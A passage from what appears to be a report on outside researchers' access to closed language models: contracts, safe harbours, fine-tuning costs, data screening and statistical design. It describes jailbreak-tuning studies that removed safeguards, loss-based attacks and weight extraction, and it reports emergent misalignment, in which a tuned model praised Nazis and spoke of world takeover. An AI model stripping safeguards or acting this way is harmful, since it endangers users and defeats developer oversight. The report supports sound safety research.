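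Kembery and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for both the risks and the benefits is mostly theoretical. They recommend that evaluators test each model under every kind of access, and that developers consider fine-tuning APIs as a way to support more uses while keeping the ability to withdraw access. That ability benefits developers, but it means a researcher may lose access to a model halfway through a project.

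In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) found that companies often made access decisions case by case and without explaining them. They wanted each company to publish its criteria for granting and revoking access. Companies would decide on chat, sampling, fine-tuning and downloadable weights separately for each of four groups, namely governments, trusted auditors, the research community and the public. Such a policy would give researchers some warning of what they might lose, but only if the company followed it. No major law at the time distinguished between these kinds of access.

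Kembery and colleagues also warn against treating access as a single scale, because a higher level is not equally risky or useful for every purpose. The same caution applies to the levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed in 2026. It is often more helpful to start from the research question. Bucknall and Trager's findings and the experiments of 2023 suggest these minimum requirements:

| Research question | Least access that can answer it |
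|---|---|
| How often does the model on sale give harmful answers? | Automated sampling from a named version that does not change during the test |
| How well does the model predict a given text? | The probabilities it assigns to the text's tokens |
| Does an ability appear only in larger models? | Sampling from a family of models that differ only in size |
| Does a customer's training data weaken refusals or change other behaviour? | Supervised fine-tuning, with sampling before and after |
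| Does the model have an ability that prompts fail to bring out? | Supervised fine-tuning may be enough to show that it does; showing that it does not requires more thorough training and may require access to internals |
| Does a new training method make the model safer? | Fine-tuning with whatever loss function or reward the method needs |
| Did a behaviour come directly from the training data? | Searches of that data, or detailed information about it |
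| Which part of the model produces a behaviour? | The ability to inspect and modify internals, perhaps through programs that the developer runs |

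## Contracts, account bans and legal protection for researchers, 2024 to 2026

The researchers who asked companies for deeper access also faced contractual risks with the access they already had. An independent researcher who fine-tunes a closed model is legally an ordinary customer, and testing whether training removes the model's refusals may break the contract. The company can then close the account, and in some circumstances it might sue.

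### What customers agree to

Businesses and researchers who use OpenAI's API accept its services agreement. Under the May 2025 version, customers agreed not to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations for the Services". OpenAI updated the agreement that December, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover consumers, include almost the same ban.

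A prompt written to trick the model into a forbidden answer fairly clearly breaks that promise. Fine-tuning is harder to classify. Training a model on Alpaca, the harmless instruction data that weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023, uses the service as OpenAI intended. But to measure the effect, the researcher has to send the tuned model harmful requests, which usage policies generally prohibit regardless of purpose.

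In November 2026, the *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explicitly forbade jailbreaking (instructing a model to produce harmful output despite its safeguards) "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Researchers therefore needed permission from the company whose product they were testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which compared the policies of seven developers, found that Google's terms also ruled out jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reported that company policies still barred researchers from jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to national security.

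Customers also agree not to use a company's model to build a rival. OpenAI's 2025 agreement forbids using outputs to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", except under a "Permitted Exception". OpenAI's older *Business Terms* explicitly allowed customers to use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Anthropic's usage policy is broader, requiring permission to train any AI model on Claude's answers.

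These clauses can hinder research unrelated to competition. A researcher might want to train Llama on a closed model's answers to see whether a behaviour passes from one to the other. OpenAI's terms allow this if the resulting model doesn't compete with OpenAI's products, while Anthropic's terms require permission whether or not it competes. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* exempt customers from the training ban only for their use of its own fine-tuning services, and the exemption doesn't cover testing safeguards.

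Anthropic enforced its competition clause against OpenAI in the summer of 2025. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic objected that OpenAI's engineers were also using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. According to *Anthropic bans OpenAI from using Claude for training* (Gülen, 2025), Anthropic ended OpenAI's general access but said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety work. So a company can separate safety testing from commercial use when it wants to. An individual academic customer has less bargaining power than OpenAI, and the commercial terms do not guarantee the same treatment.

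### What a breach can cost

The most likely penalty is account suspension. OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to warn the customer first, but can suspend without notice when it considers this reasonably necessary. If the contract ends, OpenAI deletes the customer's inputs and outputs within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. A careful researcher will have saved the training file and the model's answers, but the fine-tuned model stays with the provider, so a ban prompted by one project can also end several others.

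Anthropic accepts no liability for data a customer loses because of a suspension, and a banned customer may not return under another account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 1.45 million banned accounts between July and December 2025. That total does not show how many belonged to researchers.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement normally caps a customer's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a researcher who had spent $40 on fine-tuning would owe at most $40. A customer who breaks the restrictions loses the usual protection against claims for indirect losses, such as OpenAI's lost profits, but the cap still applies. It does not cover wilful misconduct, and OpenAI could argue that a deliberate attempt to defeat safeguards falls into that category.

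A company might also rely on anti-hacking laws. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and lets companies sue for their losses. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people who are entitled to obtain information do not break the law by obtaining it for an improper purpose. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) conclude in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, that a researcher who prompts a model through an authorised account has arguably only broken a contract. Some doubt remains because the Supreme Court did not decide whether a person must get past a technical barrier to break the law.

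The same reasoning should protect an ordinary fine-tuning job, since the researcher has paid for the right to run it. It offers less assurance to someone who studies whether harmful training data can get past the provider's screening, because testing this looks more like bypassing a barrier.

Researchers also risk being sued under American copyright law, because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works.

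People who look for flaws in ordinary software have gained some legal protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It defined such research as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security. Security researchers also won an exemption from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

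The Justice Department's policy protecting security researchers fits much AI research poorly, because a tuned model that has become biased or recites a novel may not have a "security flaw". The policy also concerns only criminal charges, so it does not stop a company from suing or closing an account. In June 2023 a petitioner asked for a new copyright exemption for research into bias in generative AI, but the US Copyright Office did not recommend it in its 2024 review. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act only encourages member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting security researchers and to exempt them from civil liability.

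OpenAI's dispute with the *New York Times* is the closest Longpre and colleagues come to an example of an AI company using such arguments against outside testing. The newspaper sued over copyright in December 2023, and OpenAI sought dismissal partly by alleging that it had hacked ChatGPT to produce its evidence. Researchers who fine-tune models to find memorised books are looking for the same kind of evidence and might reasonably worry about the same accusation, although a wealthy newspaper suing over copyright is not a typical safety researcher.

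### Did researchers hold back?

Longpre and colleagues brought together 23 specialists in AI testing, security, privacy and law, including Yi Zeng and Peter Henderson, who had helped run the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments in 2023. They reviewed company policies and pooled their own and their colleagues' experiences.

To the group's knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection (maker of the chatbot Pi) and the image-generation company Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The group withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, but one member, the artist Reid Southen, had already gone public. He found that Midjourney's system produced images very close to existing films and artworks, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions and had difficulty opening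 new accounts because Midjourney blocked the credit cards and email addresses he had used.

Midjourney changed its terms to threaten customers that if their copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

The group describes several ways researchers became more cautious. Some waited to see what happened to others before starting. Some chose milder subjects, such as text attacks instead of more disturbing images, or shared results only with close contacts because they did not know what they could safely publish. Others focused on Llama 2, where they had no account that could be banned. Researchers also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to join its access programmes.

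This evidence shows that suspensions happened and that some researchers feared them, but not how much research the fear prevented. The accounts come from informal conversations and include no count of abandoned projects. The group acknowledges that its sample leaves out people who were deterred altogether, which would make the problem look smaller than it was. However, the same paper lists dozens of published attacks on commercial models and describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, and Harrington and Vermeulen judged that companies suspended researchers fairly rarely. Rare suspensions can still have a large effect if they are unpredictable and would cut off a doctoral student's access to the main model in a thesis.

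### Two promises

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two voluntary promises, which they called safe harbours. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue or threaten anyone who did good-faith research and followed its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the research as authorised under the computer fraud law, bring no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of service that restricted the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the work was done in good faith.

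The company would still be free to close the account, so under the technical safe harbour it would promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would offer an access programme with independent review, hear appeals against suspensions and reinstate anyone it had wrongly penalised. It would also agree not to limit research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

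In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also avoid harming users or exposing private data. Neither of the company's promises would protect research that is already illegal, such as generating certain kinds of images, because a company cannot waive criminal law.

The most important condition of a safe harbour is who decides whether research was done in good faith. Anthropic and Meta already had safe harbours for conventional security research, but each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this. Such safe harbours give little protection to researchers whose findings embarrass the company, since the company could read the findings and then decide that the work was not done in good faith.

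More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for these protections. OpenAI had already responded to a draft of the paper by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Anthropic later started a bounty programme for new jailbreaks that worked across many requests in high-risk fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" if researchers disclosed what they found, but made no explicit legal promise.

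OpenAI's change came closest to the letter's request, but Klyman and colleagues reported in February 2025 that it covered academic safety research only in limited cases and that its scope remained unclear. They found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, and argued that governments should require it if companies would not provide it voluntarily.

### What six companies offered in 2024

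Harrington and Vermeulen interviewed researchers and examined six developers of closed models, mostly in the spring of 2024, with an update that August. Some of what they found:

| Company | Subsidised API access for researchers | Public explanation of enforcement | Bounty for security flaws | Explicit safe harbour for security research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Detailed | Yes | Yes |
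| Anthropic | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Google | None found | Some | Yes | No |
| Cohere | Yes | None found | Yes | No |
| Inflection | Yes | Detailed | None found | No |
| Midjourney | None found | Some | None found | No |

Credits helped researchers with small budgets, but applicants had to describe their projects to the company they planned to study. Anthropic reviewed applications about every four weeks, and OpenAI took four to six weeks. OpenAI and Cohere also listed the subjects that interested them most, which could influence what applicants proposed. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that companies could use such applications to favour research that posed little commercial threat, but they document no case of this.

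The National AI Research Resource pilot, a public programme in the United States, reduced this dependence by letting the National Science Foundation take applications for donated resources. OpenAI gave $1.25 million in API credits for work on safety, evaluation and effects on society. Microsoft gave $20 million in computing credits and access to models including GPT-4. Anthropic also donated credits, but not for research on model safety.

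Receiving free credits from one part of a company does not prevent another part from banning a researcher's account. Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven companies and found that only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney offered a way to appeal against enforcement. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for their decisions.

In 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere supplied models for a large public testing event at the hacker conference DEF CON. The event's API had no bans for inappropriate prompts and allowed far more requests than usual. Participants worked on secure laptops and reported flaws through an agreed process. The event is good evidence that a company can turn off account penalties for selected users, but supervising people in one room is easier than supervising months of remote fine-tuning.

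Harrington and Vermeulen also looked at what researchers could do once they had an account. Google gave a withdrawal date for each stable version of Gemini, which helped researchers plan. But researchers still lacked much of what they had asked for in 2023, including full families of models, and none of the developers published information about how people used their systems. A safe harbour would make the existing access safer to use, but it would not fill any of these gaps.

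### Does any protection cover fine-tuning?

By late 2026, companies had added reporting channels and customer checks, but their main terms still gave fine-tuning researchers no clear protection. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, mention fine-tuning only in a clause about copyright and similar claims. OpenAI will defend API customers against some of those claims, unless they had no right to use the fine-tuning files. The terms contain no clause on research or safety testing.

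The wording of OpenAI's safe harbour, as Longpre and colleagues reported it, comes closest to covering fine-tuning research. It refers to "academic model safety research", which could naturally include training a model and measuring its refusals. But a researcher would have to rely on that interpretation, and someone without a university post might not qualify as an academic.

In 2026, Anthropic opened another channel for its Claude Fable 5 model. Researchers can submit possible jailbreaks that unlock dangerous cybersecurity help through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. Anthropic's announcement defines jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". This definition leaves out safeguards weakened by training, and the announcement does not mention fine-tuning. The announcement also proposes a severity scale on which a jailbreak scores lower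 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The scale is sensible for judging immediate danger, but it suits private reports better than research that others need to repeat.

Anthropic's usage policy permits security work within an authorised bounty programme or disclosure policy. This exception appears under the rules on computer and network systems, separate from the ban on jailbreaking without permission, so it may not cover jailbreaking. A cautious researcher would get written authorisation that named the model, the training data and the tests.

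Anthropic's contract now also requires commercial customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. The company runs programmes for vetted users, in which it can adjust some safeguards. These checks could help a company recognise a genuine researcher, but passing one does not entitle the researcher to run tests that the policy forbids.

### Misusers posing as researchers

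Companies have a serious reason to hesitate before promising not to ban researchers. As Harrington and Vermeulen put it, a safety researcher and a malicious user look the same to a developer when both are trying to get round a model's protections. With fine-tuning, they might upload identical files. A promise that covered everyone who claimed to be a researcher would also protect criminals.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection should depend on what people do, judged afterwards. This works well for lawsuits, because a fraudster who claimed the legal safe harbour would have to show that he had reported the flaw promptly and harmed nobody, and the company would lose little by waiting for the facts before it sued. It works less well for account suspensions, since a company that investigates first may leave a criminal with access to a model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

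They propose that trusted universities, public bodies or charities review researchers in advance. Each organisation would approve its own people and take responsibility for misuse through its API keys, the codes that identify a customer's requests. This would make impersonation harder, since a criminal would have to fool an institution that could lose its own access. Companies would also have less power to turn away critics, and would not need to review every application themselves. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers using Meta's social media data.

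That precedent suggests that a university can manage access independently. It is weaker evidence that a university can prevent misuse, because social media records and a model without refusals create different dangers. A university could check a researcher's identity and plan, but it might not notice if the researcher later used the tuned model for something else, or if someone stole the key. Because it would be responsible for misuse, it might also reject the riskier projects that most need an independent reviewer.

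Institutional vetting could exclude good researchers too. Southen was an artist testing a product that affected his profession, and might have struggled to find a university to vouch for him. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that companies could choose only a few partner organisations or leave out those critical of them. They suggest that the National AI Research Resource help choose the partners, or that companies unwilling to share control set up a transparent appeals process instead.

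The two approaches would work better together. Vetted researchers could agree on a project with the company in advance and continue without automatic bans, while people outside the scheme could appeal quickly to an independent reviewer. The company could still suspend a suspicious account immediately, which would limit the danger from impostors. For a fine-tuning study, it would also have to keep the tuned model until the appeal was decided, because a successful appeal is worth much less if the model has been deleted.

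Even a vetted researcher with a protected account might be unable to run a fine-tuning job. Klyman and colleagues want the technical safe harbour to cover limits on the number of requests as well as suspensions. But the promise that Longpre and colleagues drafted is about penalties on accounts, so a company could keep it while its automatic screening rejected every training file the researcher uploaded.

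## Prices, quotas and data screening as limits on research, 2024 to 2025

From late 2024 to the end of 2025, an ordinary customer could train closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Contracts governed what researchers were allowed to try, but whether they could finish depended on the price of a training job, how many jobs the provider would run at once, the cost of using the trained model, and whether an automatic filter accepted the training file.

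### Three services

OpenAI offered the widest choice. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) gave a training price of $25 per million tokens, compared with $90 for the older GPT-4. For the first five weeks, every organisation could also train GPT-4o on a million free tokens a day, and the smaller GPT-4o mini on two million. OpenAI added the GPT-4.1 models in 2025.

OpenAI's limits on fine-tuning jobs are harder to establish. According to a reply in *Limit of fine tuned models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company had no general list of limits by model and customer class. The available figures come from customers reading their own account pages. In that thread, customers who had spent more could run 48 jobs a day, while one user had hit a limit of 20 a day for GPT-4o mini. A company in the highest spending class reported in *Finetuning rate-limit lift?* that it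 could run three jobs at once, each taking about an hour. A post in *How to purchase API subscription* lists limits of one job at a time and 24 a day. Each figure may have been right for some customer at some date. Since the limits rose with past payments, a new research account probably started with one of the lowest.

Microsoft, which sold the same OpenAI models through Azure, published its limits. In 2024, its *Azure OpenAI Service quotas and limits* allowed each resource (a separately configured instance of the service) one running fine-tuning job, 20 waiting jobs and 100 jobs in total. A customer could keep up to five tuned models in use at a time. Microsoft listed the same numbers in December 2025.

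Anthropic's customers could fine-tune only Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the Claude 3 family, and only on Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out AI models. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced a preview in July, for which customers had to apply to AWS, and the service opened to everyone on 1 November. It ran only in AWS's Oregon region. Customers elsewhere could use it only if they were free to send their data to the United States, which could be a problem for a European hospital, for example. A more serious limit for safety research was that outsiders could not train the much stronger models Anthropic was already selling.

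The unusual cost on Bedrock was for using a tuned model after training. In *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS told customers to buy reserved capacity before using a tuned model. In 2026 AWS Marketplace's *Claude 3 Haiku (Amazon Bedrock Edition)* listed training at $12 per million tokens, about half OpenAI's price for GPT-4o, and reserved capacity for a tuned model at $132 an hour. A one-month commitment lowered the hourly rate to $120, but the charge applied whether or not the customer sent any prompts, so a month would cost about $87,600. Prices in 2024 and 2025 may have differed. By comparison, 1,000 answers from the ordinary Claude 3 Haiku, with 100-token prompts and 300-token answers, would cost about 40 cents at the listed rates.

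Google sold fine-tuning for several Gemini models through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for AI. By default, Google Cloud promises each project at least one tuning job at a time across all regions and models combined, so a customer who wants to train Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro simultaneously may have to request a higher quota. Google also excludes supervised fine-tuning from its service guarantees, so researchers with deadlines have no assurance that it will be available.

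| | OpenAI | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models customers could train | GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and smaller versions | Claude 3 Haiku | Several Gemini models |
| Jobs at once | Three, by one large customer's account | Ten scheduled (2026 limit) | At least one by default |
| Examples in a job | At least 10 | 32 to 10,000 | Up to 10 million, if text only |
| Longest example | 65,536 tokens | Under 32,000 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
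| Payment for using the tuned model | By the token | By the hour, for reserved capacity | By the token |
| Screening of training data | Yes | Yes | No |

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* gives the length limit for examples and states that the service cuts off the end of any longer one. A researcher training on whole court judgments or book chapters could therefore lose text. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas* lists the limit of ten scheduled jobs as fixed, but customers can ask AWS to raise the limit on examples.

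### The price of a properly repeated experiment

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI and several universities, provides the best evidence on the cost of working across all three services. The team found that safeguards failed on fine-tunable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A fine-tuning job on a closed model cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Jobs on open-weight models took about 15 minutes on processors the team rented or owned, but those models were small.

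Because of the cost, even this team, which had staff and funding, tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro only partially. List prices help explain the decision on GPT-4. Training GPT-4o on two million tokens costs $50, at $25 per million, while the same training on GPT-4 costs $180.

Fifty dollars sounds cheap until a study needs many jobs. Suppose a team wants to know whether any of six training sets makes a model more willing to give dangerous medical advice. It tests two models, in case the effect is peculiar to one, and repeats each job five times:

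6 datasets × 5 runs × 2 models = 60 jobs

The 60 jobs cost about $3,000 at $50 each. Run one after another, they take 90 to 240 hours, or about four to ten days. A customer who can run three jobs at once would finish in 30 to 80 hours. An Azure resource could keep only five tuned models in use at a time, so the team would also have to test its 60 models there in 12 batches, removing each batch before starting the next.

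On Bedrock the plan shrinks to 30 jobs, because only one Claude model can be trained. With two million training tokens per job, training would cost $720 at the 2026 price. Renting capacity for just one hour per tuned model would add $3,960. The wait could also be longer, since AWS's *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?* gives a training time of three to four hours and allows up to 24 before a customer should complain.

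A funded laboratory can afford three thousand dollars, but that is a lot for a doctoral student. A real project usually costs more, because this figure leaves out trial runs, reruns to fix mistakes in the data, and additional datasets requested by reviewers.

These limits hinder research more than misuse. A researcher who wants to know how often a result occurs, and with which data, has to pay for all 60 jobs and wait for them to finish. A quota of one job at a time would hardly slow a criminal, who needs only one job that works and can ignore the failures.

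### Why five runs and not one

Two jobs with the same training file and settings can produce noticeably different models. Training software usually shuffles the examples and starts the adapter from random numbers, and small early differences can grow. A number called a seed determines these random choices, so researchers repeat a job with several seeds to see how much the results vary.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that the result of a fine-tuning experiment can vary widely with the random seed. They repeated Betley and colleagues' insecure-code experiment on 12 open-weight models, with two seeds each, and measured how much worse each model behaved after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. Two of the 12 behaved significantly worse with both seeds. Three did so with only one seed, so a team that ran the experiment once could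 have reported either result in good faith. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap on a ten-point scale was 0.99 with one seed, which was not statistically significant, and 2.06 with the other, which was. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the gaps were 3.06 and 4.42, so any team would have found the effect, but the size it reported would have depended partly on the seed.

Collecting more answers does not solve this problem. Suppose a team trains k models with the same data and settings, and collects m answers from each. Let σ_run² be the variance between runs and σ_ans² the variance between answers from a single model. The variance of the overall average is:

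Var = σ_run²/k + σ_ans²/(km)

Extra answers reduce only the second term, while extra runs reduce both.

Take a case where 20 percent of answers are harmful. If each harmful answer counts as 1 and each harmless one as 0, the variance between answers is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Assume also that the harmful rate varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a variance of 0.01. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the team's average and the true one, is then:

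| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 run, 1,000 answers | 10.1 points |
| 1 run, 100,000 answers | 10.0 points |
| 5 runs, 200 answers each | 4.6 points |
| 10 runs, 100 answers each | 3.4 points |

A team with a single run cannot detect this problem from its own data. The standard error calculated from its 1,000 answers alone is 1.3 points, which makes the result look about eight times as precise as it is.

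The difference between two datasets is even less certain, because both averages are uncertain. With five runs for each dataset, the standard error of the difference is 6.6 points, and the team could not confidently tell a difference of less than about 13 points from chance. With one run each, the threshold is about 28 points, which is larger than many effects that would matter to a company deploying the model.

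The assumed standard deviation of 10 percentage points may be too high for many experiments. DeepSeek-V3.1's two results imply a standard deviation of about one point on the ten-point scale, or a tenth of the scale, but most of the other gaps Schreiber and Goldstein report individually varied less. Two runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If the true figure were 2 percentage points, one run with 1,000 answers would have a standard error of 2.4 points and five runs with 200 answers each would have one of 1.5, so repeating the job would help modestly. A team can find out how much its own results vary between runs only by repeating the job.

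Prices push researchers towards the wrong design. At OpenAI's 2024 rates for a tuned GPT-4o, 1,000 answers of 300 tokens, with prompts of 100 tokens, cost just under $5, a tenth of the price of a job. It is tempting to buy one job and a great many answers. The best division of a fixed budget depends on the cost of a run, C, and of an answer, c:

m = √[(σ_ans²/σ_run²) × (C/c)]

If a job costs $50 and an answer costs half a cent, m is about 400 with the variances above. After 400 answers from each model, the team would learn more by spending its money on another run.

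Small tests can also miss rare failures. If a tuned model gave harmful answers 1 percent of the time, it would still have about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of giving none in 300 attempts. A test that finds no harmful answers in 300 attempts therefore cannot confidently rule out a rate near 1 percent. At that rate, a company that received 100,000 such requests could expect about 1,000 harmful answers.

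More answers can lower that limit cheaply, but only for the model being tested. By the same reasoning, if five training runs all produce well-behaved models, up to 45 percent of future runs could still turn out badly. Bringing that limit below 5 percent would take 59 good runs in a row, which would use nearly all of the $3,000 on one dataset and one model. Outside researchers could therefore show much more easily that customer training could damage a model than that it was safe.

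### What a rejected job proves

These calculations hold only if the fine-tuning jobs run. OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, which offered its own version of OpenAI's service, screened training files before starting a job and could refuse them.

Passing OpenAI's public moderation tool did not guarantee that a provider would accept a training file. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer had already checked every example with the tool, which flagged none of them. OpenAI's rejection message, which the customer quoted, said that the file either contained "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or tried to make the model produce outputs that violate them, without specifying which. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, described a similar conflict at Microsoft,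 whose filter had rejected a GPT-4o training file for violence.

A rejection shows that, on a particular day, an automatic filter classified more of the file as forbidden than the provider allowed. The filter may have been wrong. Even if it was right, researchers still do not know how the model would have behaved, because no training took place. A rejection also does not show that the provider's defences are strong. Murphy and colleagues found that safeguards failed at both OpenAI and Amazon even though both screened the data.

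Researchers learn more when a model fails the second check, after training, because they know the trained model gave too many harmful answers in Microsoft's own test. But Microsoft records only whether the model is fit for use, so no one can later compare how badly two blocked models did. Microsoft doesn't charge for training when a model fails this check, which helps researchers with small budgets.

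Some fine-tuning jobs fail for reasons unrelated to their data. In *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a customer reported that OpenAI finished training a GPT-4.1 mini model in about 47 minutes, but the job failed after the safety test hit an internal error three times. The version number in the test's name, refusals_v3, suggests that OpenAI revised the test from time to time.

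Changes to screening are a problem for anyone who needs to repeat an experiment. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses, an innocuous task, and the model passed OpenAI's safety test. The customer later trained a second model with the same dataset, seed and settings, and it failed. A reply in the thread said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer complained that OpenAI had blocked a dataset a month after the customer had invested in preparing it.

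Forum complaints are weak evidence of how often this happened. People whose jobs succeed have no reason to post, and outsiders cannot inspect the files to check whether they were as clean as their owners believed. The planning case is stronger evidence than the others because the customer changed nothing between the two attempts. It shows that a replication on a commercial service might fail because the provider changed its checks rather than because the original finding was false.

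### Which studies get finished

Screening also affects which results reach publication, because it is most likely to stop work whose training text looks dangerous, including some work meant to make AI safer. To promote fine-tuning, Anthropic described training Claude 3 Haiku to identify insults, threats and explicit content in online comments, which raised its accuracy from 81.5 to 99.6 percent. A model learns that task from examples of such content. Anthropic evidently managed to train its own model on them, but the filter might reject a similar file from an outsider if it mistook examples of abuse for instructions to be abusive.

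OpenAI advises customers whose models fail the safety test to see which categories caused the problem and retrain with those in mind. This is sensible for a business that wants a working product, but for a researcher it amounts to changing the experiment until the model passes. If a team removes the most troubling examples from its file and then finds only a small effect, the removal may explain why the effect is small.

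The check after training can distort results even if the researcher edits nothing. Suppose five training runs on one dataset produce models that give harmful answers 8, 12, 20, 28 and 32 percent of the time, an average of 20 percent. If the provider blocks every model above 25 percent, the researcher can test only the first three, which average 13.3 percent. The runs also appear more consistent than they were. If the provider blocks none of the models trained on a harmless comparison dataset, the difference between the two datasets will look smaller than it is.

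In practice, the provider's test differs from the researcher's, so a model could fail one and do well on the other. If the two tests measure related behaviour, though, published results will probably understate the harm. A researcher can partly address this by reporting every job submitted, with the date and the reason given for each failure. Readers would then know that two of five models were missing, though not how badly those two behaved.

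Vertex AI did not screen training data, so a study that needed harmful examples was easier to complete with Gemini than with GPT-4o or Claude. If more such studies appeared about Gemini as a result, readers might wrongly conclude that Google's models were the most fragile. Murphy and colleagues caution that their Vertex AI results might not apply even to Google's separate Gemini API, which had substantially different safety behaviour.

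Data screening makes deliberate misuse harder, but it also hinders research because the same automatic decision applies to every customer. A provider could let a reviewed project train on a rejected file and keep the resulting model in a restricted account, where the researcher could measure it and nobody else could use it. The published instructions included no such option for ordinary customers in 2024 and 2025, and many of those customers lost the service altogether in 2026.

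### Figures that providers hold back

Providers also restrict access to numerical outputs, such as the probability of each token and the loss during training. Researchers and attackers both want these numbers because they carry more information than text.

Every number a service returns from a model is calculated from the model's weights, and someone who gathers enough of these numbers may be able to work out some of the weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of some commercial models through ordinary API access. One layer is far from a usable copy, but the result gave providers a concrete reason to return less detail. Labunets and colleagues (2025) showed that the training-loss values a fine-tuning service reports could help an attacker design prompts that subvert the underlying model. An attacker who can use the loss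 to score each attempt can improve much faster than one who sees only whether it succeeded.

Token probabilities help researchers detect small changes in a model's behavior. If fine-tuning raises the chance of a harmful answer to a particular prompt from 1 to 3 percent, a researcher who sees only text needs about 760 answers from the model before training and 760 after it to have a good chance of noticing. If the harmful answer differs from the refusal at its first token, a researcher who can see that token's probabilities could measure the change from one reply by each model. Withholding the probabilities therefore makes the research slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

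As intermediate options, providers can round the figures, report only averages over many examples, or reserve the exact values for researchers they have vetted. Each option makes an attack harder but also makes the measurement less precise. The precision an honest project needs depends on the size of the effect under study.

The argument from secrecy is weaker for copies of a model saved during training, because customers would still see only the copies' answers. These copies let researchers see when a change in behaviour began. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their open-weight models every five steps during a run of about 43 steps, which was a single pass through the data. OpenAI saves a copy only at the end of each pass, so the same job on GPT-4o would give the researcher only the finished model. Saving copies more often would take up storage, and each copy would need its own safety tests.

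## What researchers learned by training closed models, and what open models could replace, 2025 to 2026

Fine-tuning services gave outside researchers little more than a trained model and a few training statistics, but that was enough to produce one of the best-known safety findings of 2025. In February, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o gave malicious answers on many subjects after they trained it to write insecure code. They named the effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against the wishes of its developers and users, and this misalignment was "emergent" because they had not explicitly trained the model to give such answers.

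### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The training file held 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with code that contained a security flaw, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by researchers at OpenAI. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. After the training, Betley and colleagues asked GPT-4o open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or described taking over the world.

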